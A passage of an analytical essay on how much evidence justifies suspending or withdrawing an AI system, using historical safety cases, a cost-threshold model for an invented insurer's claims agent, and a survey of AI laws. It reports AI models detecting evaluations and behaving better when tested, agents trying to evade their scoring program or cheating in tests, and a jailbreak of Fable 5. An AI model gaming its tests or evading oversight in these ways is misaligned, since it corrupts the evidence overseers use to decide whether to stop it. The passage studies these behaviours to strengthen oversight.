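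OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns, even when its measurements looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Under such a rule, Boisjoly's inability to give a number would not have settled the matter. But OpenAI did not say how many uneasy testers it would take to block a release. The commitment is also fairly easy to keep, because blocking an update leaves users with the old version, which is much less disruptive than suspending a model they already rely on.

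Good results are even weaker evidence if a system may behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use far better than chance, though less well than people. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it. Models may also learn about the test itself. Perez reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to evade the program that was scoring them.

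A lack of reported incidents is reassuring only if a faulty system would probably have caused incidents that people noticed. A commentary on Columbia published by Today accused NASA of treating the absence of evidence against safety as proof of safety. The insurer would make the same mistake if it took six months without reported incidents as proof that the agent was sound, because most wrongly refused customers give up rather than complain.

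This argument also has a limit, because the model's owner can never meet the burden of proof if critics dismiss every good result on the grounds that the model may have been pretending. The insurer can partly avoid this problem by having handlers independently decide a random sample of real claims, with nothing to show the agent which claims are in the sample.

### The case for a demanding standard

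A collection of disasters makes warnings look more reliable than they are, because no presidential commission investigates a launch that engineers delayed for no good reason. Suppose the head of claims receives 20 credible warnings about the agent in a year, and only one turns out to be right. If she suspends the agent for two weeks each time, it will be off for 40 weeks, 38 of them unnecessarily. Her staff will also learn to treat suspensions as a nuisance and respond more slowly to the one that matters. This is why Perez treats using a stop without cause as a failure, just as he does failing to use it when there is cause.

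Suspending a system can hurt people who rely on it. FirstEnergy told the NRC that shutting Davis-Besse early might affect the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio, and that a separate inspection would expose workers to more radiation. The company had an interest in emphasising these harms, but they may still have been real. Similarly, suspending an insurer's AI agent on suspicion could delay money that a family needs this week to repair a hole in its roof.

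The power to stop a system on mere suspicion is also easy to abuse. The US Commerce Department sent the June directive, as an official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government has not published the directive, and Perez notes that it has not stated a legal basis. Less than four months earlier, the government had ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses. No public evidence connects the two orders, but outsiders can't rule out a connection without knowing the reasons for the June directive. If the government had to produce evidence, the company could contest it and a court could review it. Officials may not even need an order, since OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that June, under protest, at the government's request.

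Finally, a developer that suspends its model may lose customers to rivals with weaker safeguards, which could increase the risk the suspension was supposed to reduce. A company that expects to lose customers whenever it reports a problem also has a reason not to look hard for problems. This argument is strongest when one company has to stop alone, and much weaker against a rule that applies to every developer.

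### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic did not dispute that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, but it denied that the discovery was serious. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the demonstration it saw turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company argued that no developer can stop every jailbreak, so recalling models over one this narrow would halt almost all new releases in the industry. It also said it had received no reports of a worrying jailbreak that led to harm.

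Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail about the evidence, which came from researchers at Amazon. In one case, they got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, suspending Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

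Anthropic's strongest argument is that if any jailbreak were enough to justify a suspension, hardly anyone could release a model. The lack of harm is a weaker argument, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and a government that must wait for an attack can't prevent the first one. The evidence also comes mostly from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from playing down the risk. Officials may have known something that Anthropic didn't, but they have not published their account.

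The two sides disagreed less than the dispute suggests. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law, and acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would need and how easily people could find the technique. Such a score would help people agree on how serious a jailbreak is, but it wouldn't settle who has to prove the score when a developer and a government disagree.

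### The drilling moratorium

In 2010, a court considered how much a government must show to justify a suspension. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting an enormous spill. In late May, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, halting work on 33 other wells, although nobody had shown that those wells were unsafe. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, and other companies sued.

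On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He held that the department had not adequately explained why the failure of one rig made all the others an immediate danger. He also noted that the department's report gave the impression that the experts it had consulted supported a general halt, when some of them had not. In July the department issued a new suspension with fuller reasons, including that a second spill would be hard to deal with while the first was still tying up ships and equipment. It lifted this suspension in October, several weeks early.

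The department had estimated in July that the halt could eliminate about 23,000 jobs. In a September report, the government put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000, partly because companies had kept more of their skilled workers than expected. Even the lower estimate meant serious hardship for people who had nothing to do with the explosion. But the gap between the estimates shows that predictions of a halt's economic effects deserve the same scrutiny as predictions of harm.

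Feldman wanted the government to give reasons that connected the evidence to everything it had stopped. He did not require proof that another rig would explode, though people who want proof before any suspension sometimes take comfort in his ruling. The June directive would have had trouble meeting even Feldman's standard in public.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators faced the same evidence problem in March 2019 and resolved it at different speeds. On 10 March a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia, killing 189. China grounded the model the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March as a precaution. The US Federal Aviation Administration said that day that it had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the model on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two planes had followed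 similar paths before they crashed.

China's regulator had strong reason to suspect a fault when it grounded the MAX, because two planes of this new model had crashed within a short time, both soon after take-off. The FAA held off for two more days because it was waiting for proof of a common cause. No other MAX crashed in that time, so the delay did no harm.

The more serious delay came after the first crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, faulty flight-control software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Much as in the second vote on Davis-Besse, the FAA judged that it could wait because an accident in any particular month seemed unlikely. The second crash happened before the fix was ready.

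The grounding also shifted the burden of proof from critics, who had needed to show that the MAX was dangerous, to Boeing, which now had to show that it was safe. The FAA did not let the plane fly passengers again until November 2020, about 20 months after the grounding.

### Temporary and permanent measures

The engineers at Thiokol wanted to delay the launch until the weather was warmer, not to end the shuttle programme. Their case is a good argument for stopping a system briefly on inconclusive evidence when the feared harm is grave, and for requiring the people who run it to show that it is safe to continue. If the alarm is false, the organisation loses some days of work, but it may use them to find out what was wrong with the alarm.

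The arguments for a demanding standard are reasons to limit such a stop, but not to rule it out. Whoever orders it should give reasons and stop only the work that the evidence concerns. If the insurer's doubts are about storm damage, the head of claims can send those claims to human handlers and let the agent keep processing claims for burst pipes. She should also count her false alarms, because a trigger that is wrong 19 times out of 20 probably needs changing.

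Temporary suspensions can last a long time, as the grounding of the 737 MAX did. Each additional week does more harm to customers, gives rivals a greater advantage and leaves more opportunity for abuse. Dividing the burden between the authority and the owner seems fairer than making every suspension expire unless the person who ordered it can justify an extension, because automatic expiry would reward an owner who withheld evidence and waited. The authority would have to state what would satisfy it, and the owner would then have to show that it had met those conditions. Anthropic had no stated condition to meet when it lost Fable 5 in June.

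Withdrawal needs a stronger case than suspension because it gives up the system's benefits for good and removes much of the reason to find out whether the fear was justified. Neither the shuttle accidents nor Davis-Besse supports ending a system's use on suspicion alone. The people who want a withdrawal should normally have to prove the fault, after the owner has had a chance to answer. There is an exception if the system could do grave harm and its owner, given a fair amount of time and a clear test, still can't show that it is safe. That failure is reason enough to keep the system off indefinitely, which amounts to withdrawing it.

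Neither measure should require a catastrophe first. Robodebt caused no single disaster that everyone could see, so a rule requiring catastrophic failure would have let it continue.

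## How can an evidence threshold be calculated?

If a suspension doesn't require proof of disaster, the head of claims still has to decide how much evidence is enough. An evidence threshold is how probable a fault must be before a given action is worth taking. She can calculate it from *H*, the harm that the action would prevent during the investigation if the suspected fault is real, and *C*, the cost of the action, which she incurs whether or not there is a fault. She then compares the threshold with *p*, the probability that the fault is real.

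### The decision rule

Suppose the fault, if real, would do harm *X* during the investigation. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pX*. If she acts, she pays *C* for certain and still risks whatever harm the action fails to prevent, so the expected cost is *C* + *p*(*X* − *H*). Acting is cheaper when

*C* + *p*(*X* − *H*) < *pX*, which simplifies to *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*.

The total harm *X* drops out, so she needs to estimate only the part the action would prevent. If she has several options, she should choose the one with the largest *pH* − *C*, and do nothing if that value is negative for every option.

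Meteorologists use the same calculation, which they call the cost-loss model, to decide when a forecast justifies precautions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to answers that may be faulty. An answer with a 30% chance of being wrong should go to review if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

Pauker and Kassirer developed a medical version of this threshold for deciding whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues explain in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *benefit* / *harm*). The benefit is the net gain to a patient who has the disease, and the harm is the net loss to one who doesn't. For the insurer, the benefit is *H* − *C* and the harm is *C*, so the formula again reduces to *C* / *H*.

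Two mistakes are easy to make when estimating *H*. The first is to use the harm that the fault does instead of the harm that the action prevents. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), which is about restarting AI agents that seem to be failing, shows that even a perfect failure detector produces no extra successes if the restarted agent would fail as well. If the insurer's handlers would make the same mistakes as the agent, suspending the agent prevents no harm, even when the fault is certain. The second mistake is to count the probability twice. If the data team estimates the harm by averaging over good weeks and bad ones, its figure already includes the chance that there is no fault, so multiplying it by *p* understates the danger.

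### The insurer's figures

Suppose the head of claims suspects that the agent is overpaying large claims, and that an investigation will take five days. The figures are invented. The fault, if real, costs $2m a day, so a full suspension would prevent $10m of losses. Temporary staff would cost $40,000 a day plus $100,000 for the switchover, or $300,000 in total. She could instead narrow the agent's work by sending only the large claims to handlers, which would prevent $8m of the losses and cost $60,000.

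| Total cost over five days | If the fault is real | If there is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10m | $0 |
| Narrow | $2.06m | $60,000 |
| Suspend | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Narrowing the agent's work beats doing nothing when *p* is above $60,000 / $8m, or 0.75%. Suspension beats doing nothing when *p* is above $300,000 / $10m, or 3%, but that threshold matters only if she can't narrow the agent's work. Suspending instead of narrowing costs an extra $240,000 and prevents an extra $2m of losses, so it is worthwhile only above 12%. She should therefore leave the agent alone below 0.75%, narrow its work between 0.75% and 12%, and suspend it above 12%.

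These thresholds are far below what most people would call proof. Under them, a warning that is right only one time in 20, which implies a *p* of 5%, is too weak to justify suspending the agent but strong enough to justify narrowing its work.

A shorter investigation raises the threshold, because the insurer pays the $100,000 switching cost however short the suspension is. A one-day suspension would cost $140,000 and prevent $2m of harm, which raises the threshold for suspending the system rather than doing nothing from 3% to 7%.

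### What dependence does to the threshold

Now suppose three years have passed. The insurer has fewer handlers and more customers, and a five-day suspension costs $3m. The suspected fault is the same, and narrowing still costs $60,000. The table gives *pH* − *C*, the expected gain from each action compared with doing nothing.

| Probability of a fault | Narrow | Suspend at $300,000 | Suspend at $3m |
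|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$20,000 | −$250,000 | −$2.95m |
| 5% | $340,000 | $200,000 | −$2.5m |
| 15% | $1.14m | $1.2m | −$1.5m |
| 50% | $3.94m | $4.7m | $2m |
| 100% | $7.94m | $9.7m | $7m |

Suspension is now better than doing nothing only if the probability of a fault is above 30%, and it is never better than narrowing. Even if she were certain of the fault, suspending instead of narrowing would cost an extra $2.94m and prevent an extra $2m of losses. Narrowing is better than suspension at every probability once a suspension costs more than $2.06m.

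If the cost rose above $10m, she could not justify a five-day suspension, even compared with doing nothing. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) reaches the same result for companies deciding whether to replace a forecasting model. If replacing the model costs more than the largest loss this could avoid, no amount of evidence can justify replacing it.

The agent is as dangerous as it was three years earlier, but the insurer now needs a probability ten times as high to justify suspending it. Most of that increase comes from the insurer's own decisions about staffing and sales. A manager who looks only at today's costs will correctly conclude that she should keep running a system she has good reason to distrust. She should also calculate how much the threshold has risen since last year, because the increase shows how much the company has reduced her freedom to stop the agent.

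Dependence does much less harm here because narrowing the system's scope still costs little. If nobody had built a way to separate the large claims from the rest, she would have to choose between a suspension costing $3m and a possible $10m loss.

### From an alarm to a probability

The rule needs a value for *p*, and an alarm doesn't supply one directly. Suppose the agent has the fault in 1% of weeks, and a weekly check raises an alarm in 90% of weeks with the fault and 5% of weeks without it. When the alarm goes off, the probability that the fault is present is about 15%, although many people would guess that the fault is probably real.

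Over 1,000 weeks, the fault would be present in 10, and the check would catch it in 9 of them. The other 990 weeks would produce about 50 false alarms. So about 9 alarms in 59 would be real. Bayes' rule gives the exact figure:

*p* = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%.

An alarm is therefore false more than five times out of six, but it still justifies suspending the agent in the first case, because 15% is above the 12% threshold. The expected value of suspending is only about $68,000 higher than that of narrowing the agent's work. In the second case, when a suspension costs $3m, she should narrow the work instead.

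A week without an alarm lowers *p* from 1% to about 0.1%, well below the threshold for narrowing. Without any check, *p* would stay at 1%, and she should keep the agent's work narrowed all the time. The insurer can let the agent handle large claims only because the check is decent.

She can also have handlers recheck a sample of claims before suspending. Suppose the recheck is as reliable as the first check and its errors are independent of the first check's. If the handlers also find the fault, *p* rises to about 77%. If they don't, it falls to about 2%, and narrowing is enough. Independence is a strong assumption, because two checks that use the same faulty data may both be wrong.

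How much an alarm should change her mind depends on the ratio of the two rates, here 90% to 5%, or 18 to 1. A high detection rate means little by itself. Kaur (2026) makes this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, its result doesn't help tell them apart.

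Kaur also calculates how much reassurance clean tests can provide. Consider a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator would need 915 tests without a failure to accept that the model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and 92,097 to accept that it is 0.005% rather than 0.01%. At the insurer, a few hundred clean rechecks could largely rule out a common error, but they would provide almost no evidence about a fault that affects one claim in 10,000.

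### How many false alarms are too many?

Suppose the insurer runs a check with a 5% false-alarm rate every week. If the agent is sound all year and the checks are independent, the chance of no alarms in 52 checks is 0.95^52, or about 7%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 93%, and the insurer should expect two or three over the year.

Whether that is too many false alarms depends on what each one costs. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for robots, calculates a break-even false-alarm rate by dividing the expected savings from stopping real failures by the cost of a false alarm. In the insurer's first case, suspending the agent at every alarm is better than never intervening if the check raises a false alarm in fewer than about 29% of sound weeks. When a suspension costs $3m, the limit falls to about 2%. The check's false-alarm rate is 5%, so it is good enough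 to trigger a suspension in the first case but not in the second.

If the insurer adds new claims to the same file and tests the whole file each time, the checks share data, so the risk of a false result grows more slowly than it would with independent checks. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* simulated this kind of repeated testing for experiments that compare two versions of a product. With a nominal error rate of 5%, testing the data twice raised the chance of a false result above 8%, and testing four times raised it above 11%.

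### What clinical trials do

Medical researchers face this problem whenever they look at a trial's results before it ends. They usually measure the strength of evidence with a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. The p-value is not the probability *p* in the decision rule. In a trial with one analysis, researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If they applied that limit at every look, they would too often stop a trial because of an early fluke.

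Stopping boundaries are stricter limits that researchers set in advance. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares them for a trial with five evenly spaced analyses. Under the Haybittle–Peto boundary, researchers need a p-value below 0.001 to stop at any of the first four analyses, and can use the ordinary 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulates, from a required difference of about 4.6 standard errors at the first analysis to about 2.0 at the last, which is a p-value of roughly 0.04. The Pocock boundary uses the same p-value limit, about 0.016, at every analysis.

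These limits still allow a trial to stop early when the evidence is strong. A Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots from stroke patients planned to enrol 690 people. At the first analysis, after 174 of them had completed 90 days, the p-value was 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125, so the researchers stopped enrolling patients.

A trial may reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. If researchers wrongly conclude that a drug works, doctors may give it to thousands of people for years. If they wrongly conclude that it is harmful, the world may lose a useful drug, but a temporary halt gives them a chance to correct the mistake. Continuing a trial also exposes participants to the suspected harm, and they agreed to take part expecting that somebody would protect them. *Bayesian group sequential designs for phase III emergency medicine trials* describes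 a design for testing adrenaline that has separate stopping limits for benefit and harm.

Ciolino and colleagues advise monitors to weigh harm against a treatment's likely benefit rather than follow any statistical limit mechanically. Investigators in a trial of atabecestat, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, stopped giving the drug after 557 of a planned 1,650 people had joined. Some participants had serious signs of liver damage, and the investigators judged that the drug's possible benefits no longer justified the risk. Independent monitoring committees usually advise on such decisions, and they treat statistical limits as guides.

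The insurer should borrow the asymmetry, requiring strong evidence before giving the agent more authority and accepting weaker evidence for taking some away. It should be more careful about borrowing the boundaries. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary suits a trial because the treatment's effect is present from the start and evidence about it accumulates. An agent's fault may begin in any week, including the first, so the insurer has no good reason to be least willing to act at the beginning. A trial also has a planned end, whereas the insurer may run its checks indefinitely.

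Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that an ordinary test repeated forever on a stable model will eventually raise a false alarm. Statisticians have developed "anytime-valid" tests to solve this. Such a test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets every week that the agent has a fault, at odds that would be fair if it had none. If the agent has no fault, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the general result, Ville's inequality, by which the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1/α is at most α. The insurer can therefore raise an alarm at $20 and limit its lifetime risk of a false one to 5%.

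Anytime-valid tests can greatly reduce false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared methods for detecting changes in AI systems that evaluate language models. A common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the stable data streams from one dataset and 67% from another, while an anytime-valid test did so on about 3%. But such tests can be slow, and this one took much longer than others to detect a change affecting only part of the data.

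Their guarantees also depend on assumptions that real data may violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested this approach on real forecasts, and one type of detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold. Most of the damage came from the automatic response to the alarms, and none of the statistical methods the paper discusses limits the damage a wrong response can do. Even with an excellent test, the insurer needs to compare *pH* with *C* after an alarm.

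### Harm that nobody can undo

Some harms are permanent, and this can justify waiting even when going ahead has positive expected value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea for decisions such as whether to develop wild land, and Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. A landowner who keeps a forest today can still clear it tomorrow, but if she clears it today, she can't restore it after learning that it was valuable. The value of being able to decide after learning more is called option value, or quasi-option value.

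Suppose the agent is about to delete the insurer's old claim records permanently, keeping only its own summaries. Deleting them would save $100,000. There is a 10% chance that the summaries are faulty, in which case the insurer would lose $800,000 without the originals. The expected value of deleting the records now is $100,000 − 0.10 × $800,000 = $20,000, compared with $0 for keeping them forever.

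But the insurer could wait a week, at a cost of $2,000, to find out whether the summaries are sound, and delete the records only if they are. The expected value of waiting is 0.90 × $100,000 − $2,000 = $88,000, which is $68,000 more than deleting them now.

Let *V* be the uncertain value of going ahead, and let refusing be worth zero. Someone who must decide now gets the larger of zero and the average of *V*. Someone who can wait to learn *V* gets the average of the larger of zero and *V*, because she can refuse whenever *V* turns out to be negative. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that waiting is worth at least as much as deciding now, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

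This lowers the threshold for a pause. If the insurer had to choose today between deleting the records and keeping them forever, it should keep them only if the chance of a fault is above 12.5%. If it can pause for a week, it should do so whenever that chance is above about 0.3%. The head of claims might therefore block permanent deletions on a faint suspicion while letting the agent continue its other work.

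Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that an analysis that properly accounts for future choices already includes option value, so it shouldn't be added to *H* afterwards. The rule *pH* > *C* gives the same 0.3% threshold when *H* is the $700,000 net loss that a pause would prevent and *C* is the pause's $2,000 cost. Fisher and Hanemann also stress that irreversible actions can be right. If the summaries were almost certainly sound, the insurer should delete the records at once.

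The argument for waiting weakens if the insurer can learn about a fault only by running the agent. Fisher and Hanemann compare this with oil exploration, where a company may have to drill wells to find out what is there. They add that a small amount of activity may provide most of the information. For the insurer, that would favour narrowing the agent's work instead of suspending it, or having the agent process copies of claims while people make the real decisions.

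Acting and waiting may also both cause permanent harm. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives climate policy as an example: governments can't recover money they spend on cutting emissions, but they can't easily reverse warming either. A suspension might similarly drive away customers who never return, or delay a roof repair until rain has ruined the house. The head of claims would then have to weigh such losses against what she preserves by waiting.

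### Where the method fails

The most obvious difficulty is that *p* may be unknown. The 15% figure assumed that a fault is present in 1% of weeks, but a new agent has no record from which to estimate that rate. If the true rate were 0.5%, *p* after an alarm would be about 8%, and she should only narrow the agent's work. If it were 2%, *p* would be about 27%, and she should suspend the agent. Often, though, she only needs to know whether *p* is above or below a threshold. After an alarm, narrowing the agent's work is better than doing nothing unless the fault is rarer than about one week in 2,400, or once in 46 years. She can be confident that the fault is more common than that without knowing its rate precisely.

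The person doing the calculation may also leave out harm to other people. Suppose the fault is refusing valid claims, which costs $2m a day in total, and the insurer bears only $100,000 of that while customers bear the rest. If the insurer counts only its own losses, narrowing the agent's work prevents $400,000 of harm and suspension prevents $500,000. The insurer would then narrow the work only if the probability of a fault were above 15%, and would never prefer suspension, even if the fault were proven. The head of claims could follow the rule carefully and still leave thousands of families to bear the losses. Regulators therefore have a good reason to insist that *H* includes harm to customers, though *C* must then include the harm that delays do to them.

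People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much each harm matters. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the medical formula to account for patients who mind a treatment's harms more, or less, than the harms of the disease. If a director gave the costs of acting twice the weight, the threshold for suspending rather than narrowing would rise from 12% to 24%, and the 15% alarm would no longer justify a suspension. Directors may also disagree about risk. A certain loss of $10m and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion have the same average, but the larger loss could bankrupt the insurer. The calculation can't settle these disagreements, but the directors can use it to check whether their disagreement changes the decision.

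The most serious failure occurs when the system can influence the evidence about itself. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, but Perez argues that a capable AI agent can itself corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. He cites July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every frontier model attempted to cheat.

If the insurer's agent behaved better whenever it detected a check, the detection rate might fall from 90% to 30% without anyone noticing. A week without an alarm would then leave *p* at 0.74%, but the head of claims would still believe it was 0.1%. Kaur notes that calibrating a test on a model known to be dangerous has the same problem, because the test may work less well on a model that realises it is being tested. More checks of the same kind won't fix this. Besides having handlers decide a hidden sample of claims,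 the insurer can use evidence that the agent can't alter, such as bank records of payments and independent inspections of the damaged houses.

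## What do laws and company policies already provide?

The head of claims can calculate her own threshold for stopping the agent, but few laws set one for her or give somebody else the power to stop it. Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, government orders, technical standards and company policies, and found binding rules on stopping AI in only seven. He counted any power to order a halt, any duty to carry one out and any requirement to build in the means of stopping.

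Only three of the seven laws reach a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four mainly cut off a service or someone's use of it. Under Chinese rules that took effect in July 2026, for example, a company offering a humanlike chatbot must limit or stop the service if it discovers a major security threat. If a customer removes a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, California's AI Transparency Act requires the developer to revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

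The count depends on which instruments are included. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws about companion chatbots, none of which requires an operator to end a conversation. If they counted as one entry, the figure would be seven out of 28. Perez also leaves out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as Texas's power to suspend the authorisation of a self-driving vehicle. An insurance regulator may also have general powers over how insurers handle claims, whether a person or a program decides them. The survey therefore shows that laws written for AI rarely provide for stopping it, but doesn't establish whether the same is true of the law as a whole.

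### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has several provisions on stopping AI systems, but the ones most relevant to systems in daily use do not apply yet. They belong to the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026 but were postponed by a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery, and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

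| Article | Who acts | When | What they can do | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | When that person decides to | Halt the system "in a safe state" | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(5) | The operator | It has reason to consider that the system may present a risk | Suspend its own use and notify others | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
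| 79 to 81 | A national authority | A system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules | Require a fix, withdrawal or recall | Now |
| 82 | A national authority | A high-risk system follows the rules but still presents a risk | Require "all appropriate measures" | Now |
| 83 | A national authority | A formal breach continues, such as missing documents | Restrict, prohibit or recall the system | Now |
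| 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | It considers the step necessary | Make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Now |

Article 14 of the Act requires the developer to supply a high-risk system in a form that the operator's staff can interrupt, and a related article requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures. But the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. A developer could supply the insurer with a stop button that halts the agent's output but leaves half-finished payments in two systems.

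Article 26(5) bears most directly on how much evidence a suspension should require, and it requires very little. The operator must suspend a high-risk system once it has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator doesn't need to prove a fault or wait for harm. An operator that followed this rule would suspend a system on much weaker evidence than NASA's managers demanded from Boisjoly.

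This duty is weak because the operator judges for itself whether it has such a reason. Perez points out that the developer writes the instructions, and that the operator has no independent way to find the risks that remain when it follows them. The operator usually can't inspect the model. An airline doesn't build its planes either, but it has its own engineers and flight data, and an independent investigator examines serious accidents. The duty also covers only the operator's own use. If one hospital suspends a system it distrusts, another hospital may keep using it until the developer or an authority acts.

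The duty would probably not apply to the insurer's agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not decisions about home insurance claims.

National authorities already have their powers, but they will have less to enforce until the high-risk duties begin. If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't, the authority must act itself. Article 82 is useful because companies can't defend themselves by showing that they followed every rule. These powers mostly concern whether a company may sell a system. They cover systems already in use only because the Act's definition of "recall" includes disabling them. Article 14 requires developers to build in a way to stop the system, but no authority can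 use it.

The Commission's power under Article 93 covers the general-purpose models on which other products run. The article uses the word "requesting" for these measures, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission made the developer of the insurer's model withdraw it from the EU, the head of claims would lose the agent regardless of what she thought of its performance.

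Perez's strongest criticism is that the Act specifies whom these people must notify but not how they should work together to stop a system. An operator that suspends a system must inform the developer and the authority, and a developer that takes corrective action must inform its distributors and operators, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. Developers generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if somebody has died.

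The Act can also assign responsibility to the company less able to act. If a company puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it, the Act generally treats that company as the new provider. The original developer may still run the model, but it then only has to cooperate with the new provider and give it information and reasonable technical access. The Act requires this help for regulatory compliance rather than for stopping the system.

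### Vietnam and Korea

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly than any other national law in the survey. Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, temporarily suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

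But Article 12 applies only after a serious incident. A separate provision of Vietnam's law allows earlier action against systems that were already running when the law took effect. These systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and during that time the authority can have a system suspended if it finds a risk of serious harm.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", even if no incident has occurred. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the law doesn't require companies to build in an emergency shutdown. It only lets the science minister recommend it, so an agency could order a company to activate a control that doesn't exist. Perez doubts that the arrangement would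 work in an emergency, because dozens of officials could make the request and none of them is responsible for doing so.

Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't fix this. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation, and it pays for research into how emergency shutdown might work.

Korea's trigger would not cover the insurer's most likely faults, because an agent that wrongly refuses claims for roof repairs rarely threatens anyone's life. This is a reasonable limit on a power that so many officials hold. Such a law is designed for emergencies, so slow, widespread harm like Robodebt's needs another rule.

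### The United States

American federal law gives no agency a specific power to stop a running AI system. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The relevant section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. The order assigns AI security work to five senior officials but puts none of them in charge. When the government acted against Anthropic's models a week later, it used export controls.

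The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, recommends internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary and contains nothing about halting a system.

State laws have concentrated on reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Both require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. But neither law specifies what officials should do with such a report or gives them power to interrupt the model, so a state office could learn within a day that a model was dangerous and then have to ask the developer to turn it off.

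A more demanding rule applies to the federal government's own AI. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to discontinue "high-impact" AI that doesn't meet minimum practices such as testing and monitoring. AI is high-impact if it is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency has the burden of proof, so it is supposed to stop using a system if it can't show compliance. The memorandum isn't among Perez's forty instruments, so his count may be slightly too low.

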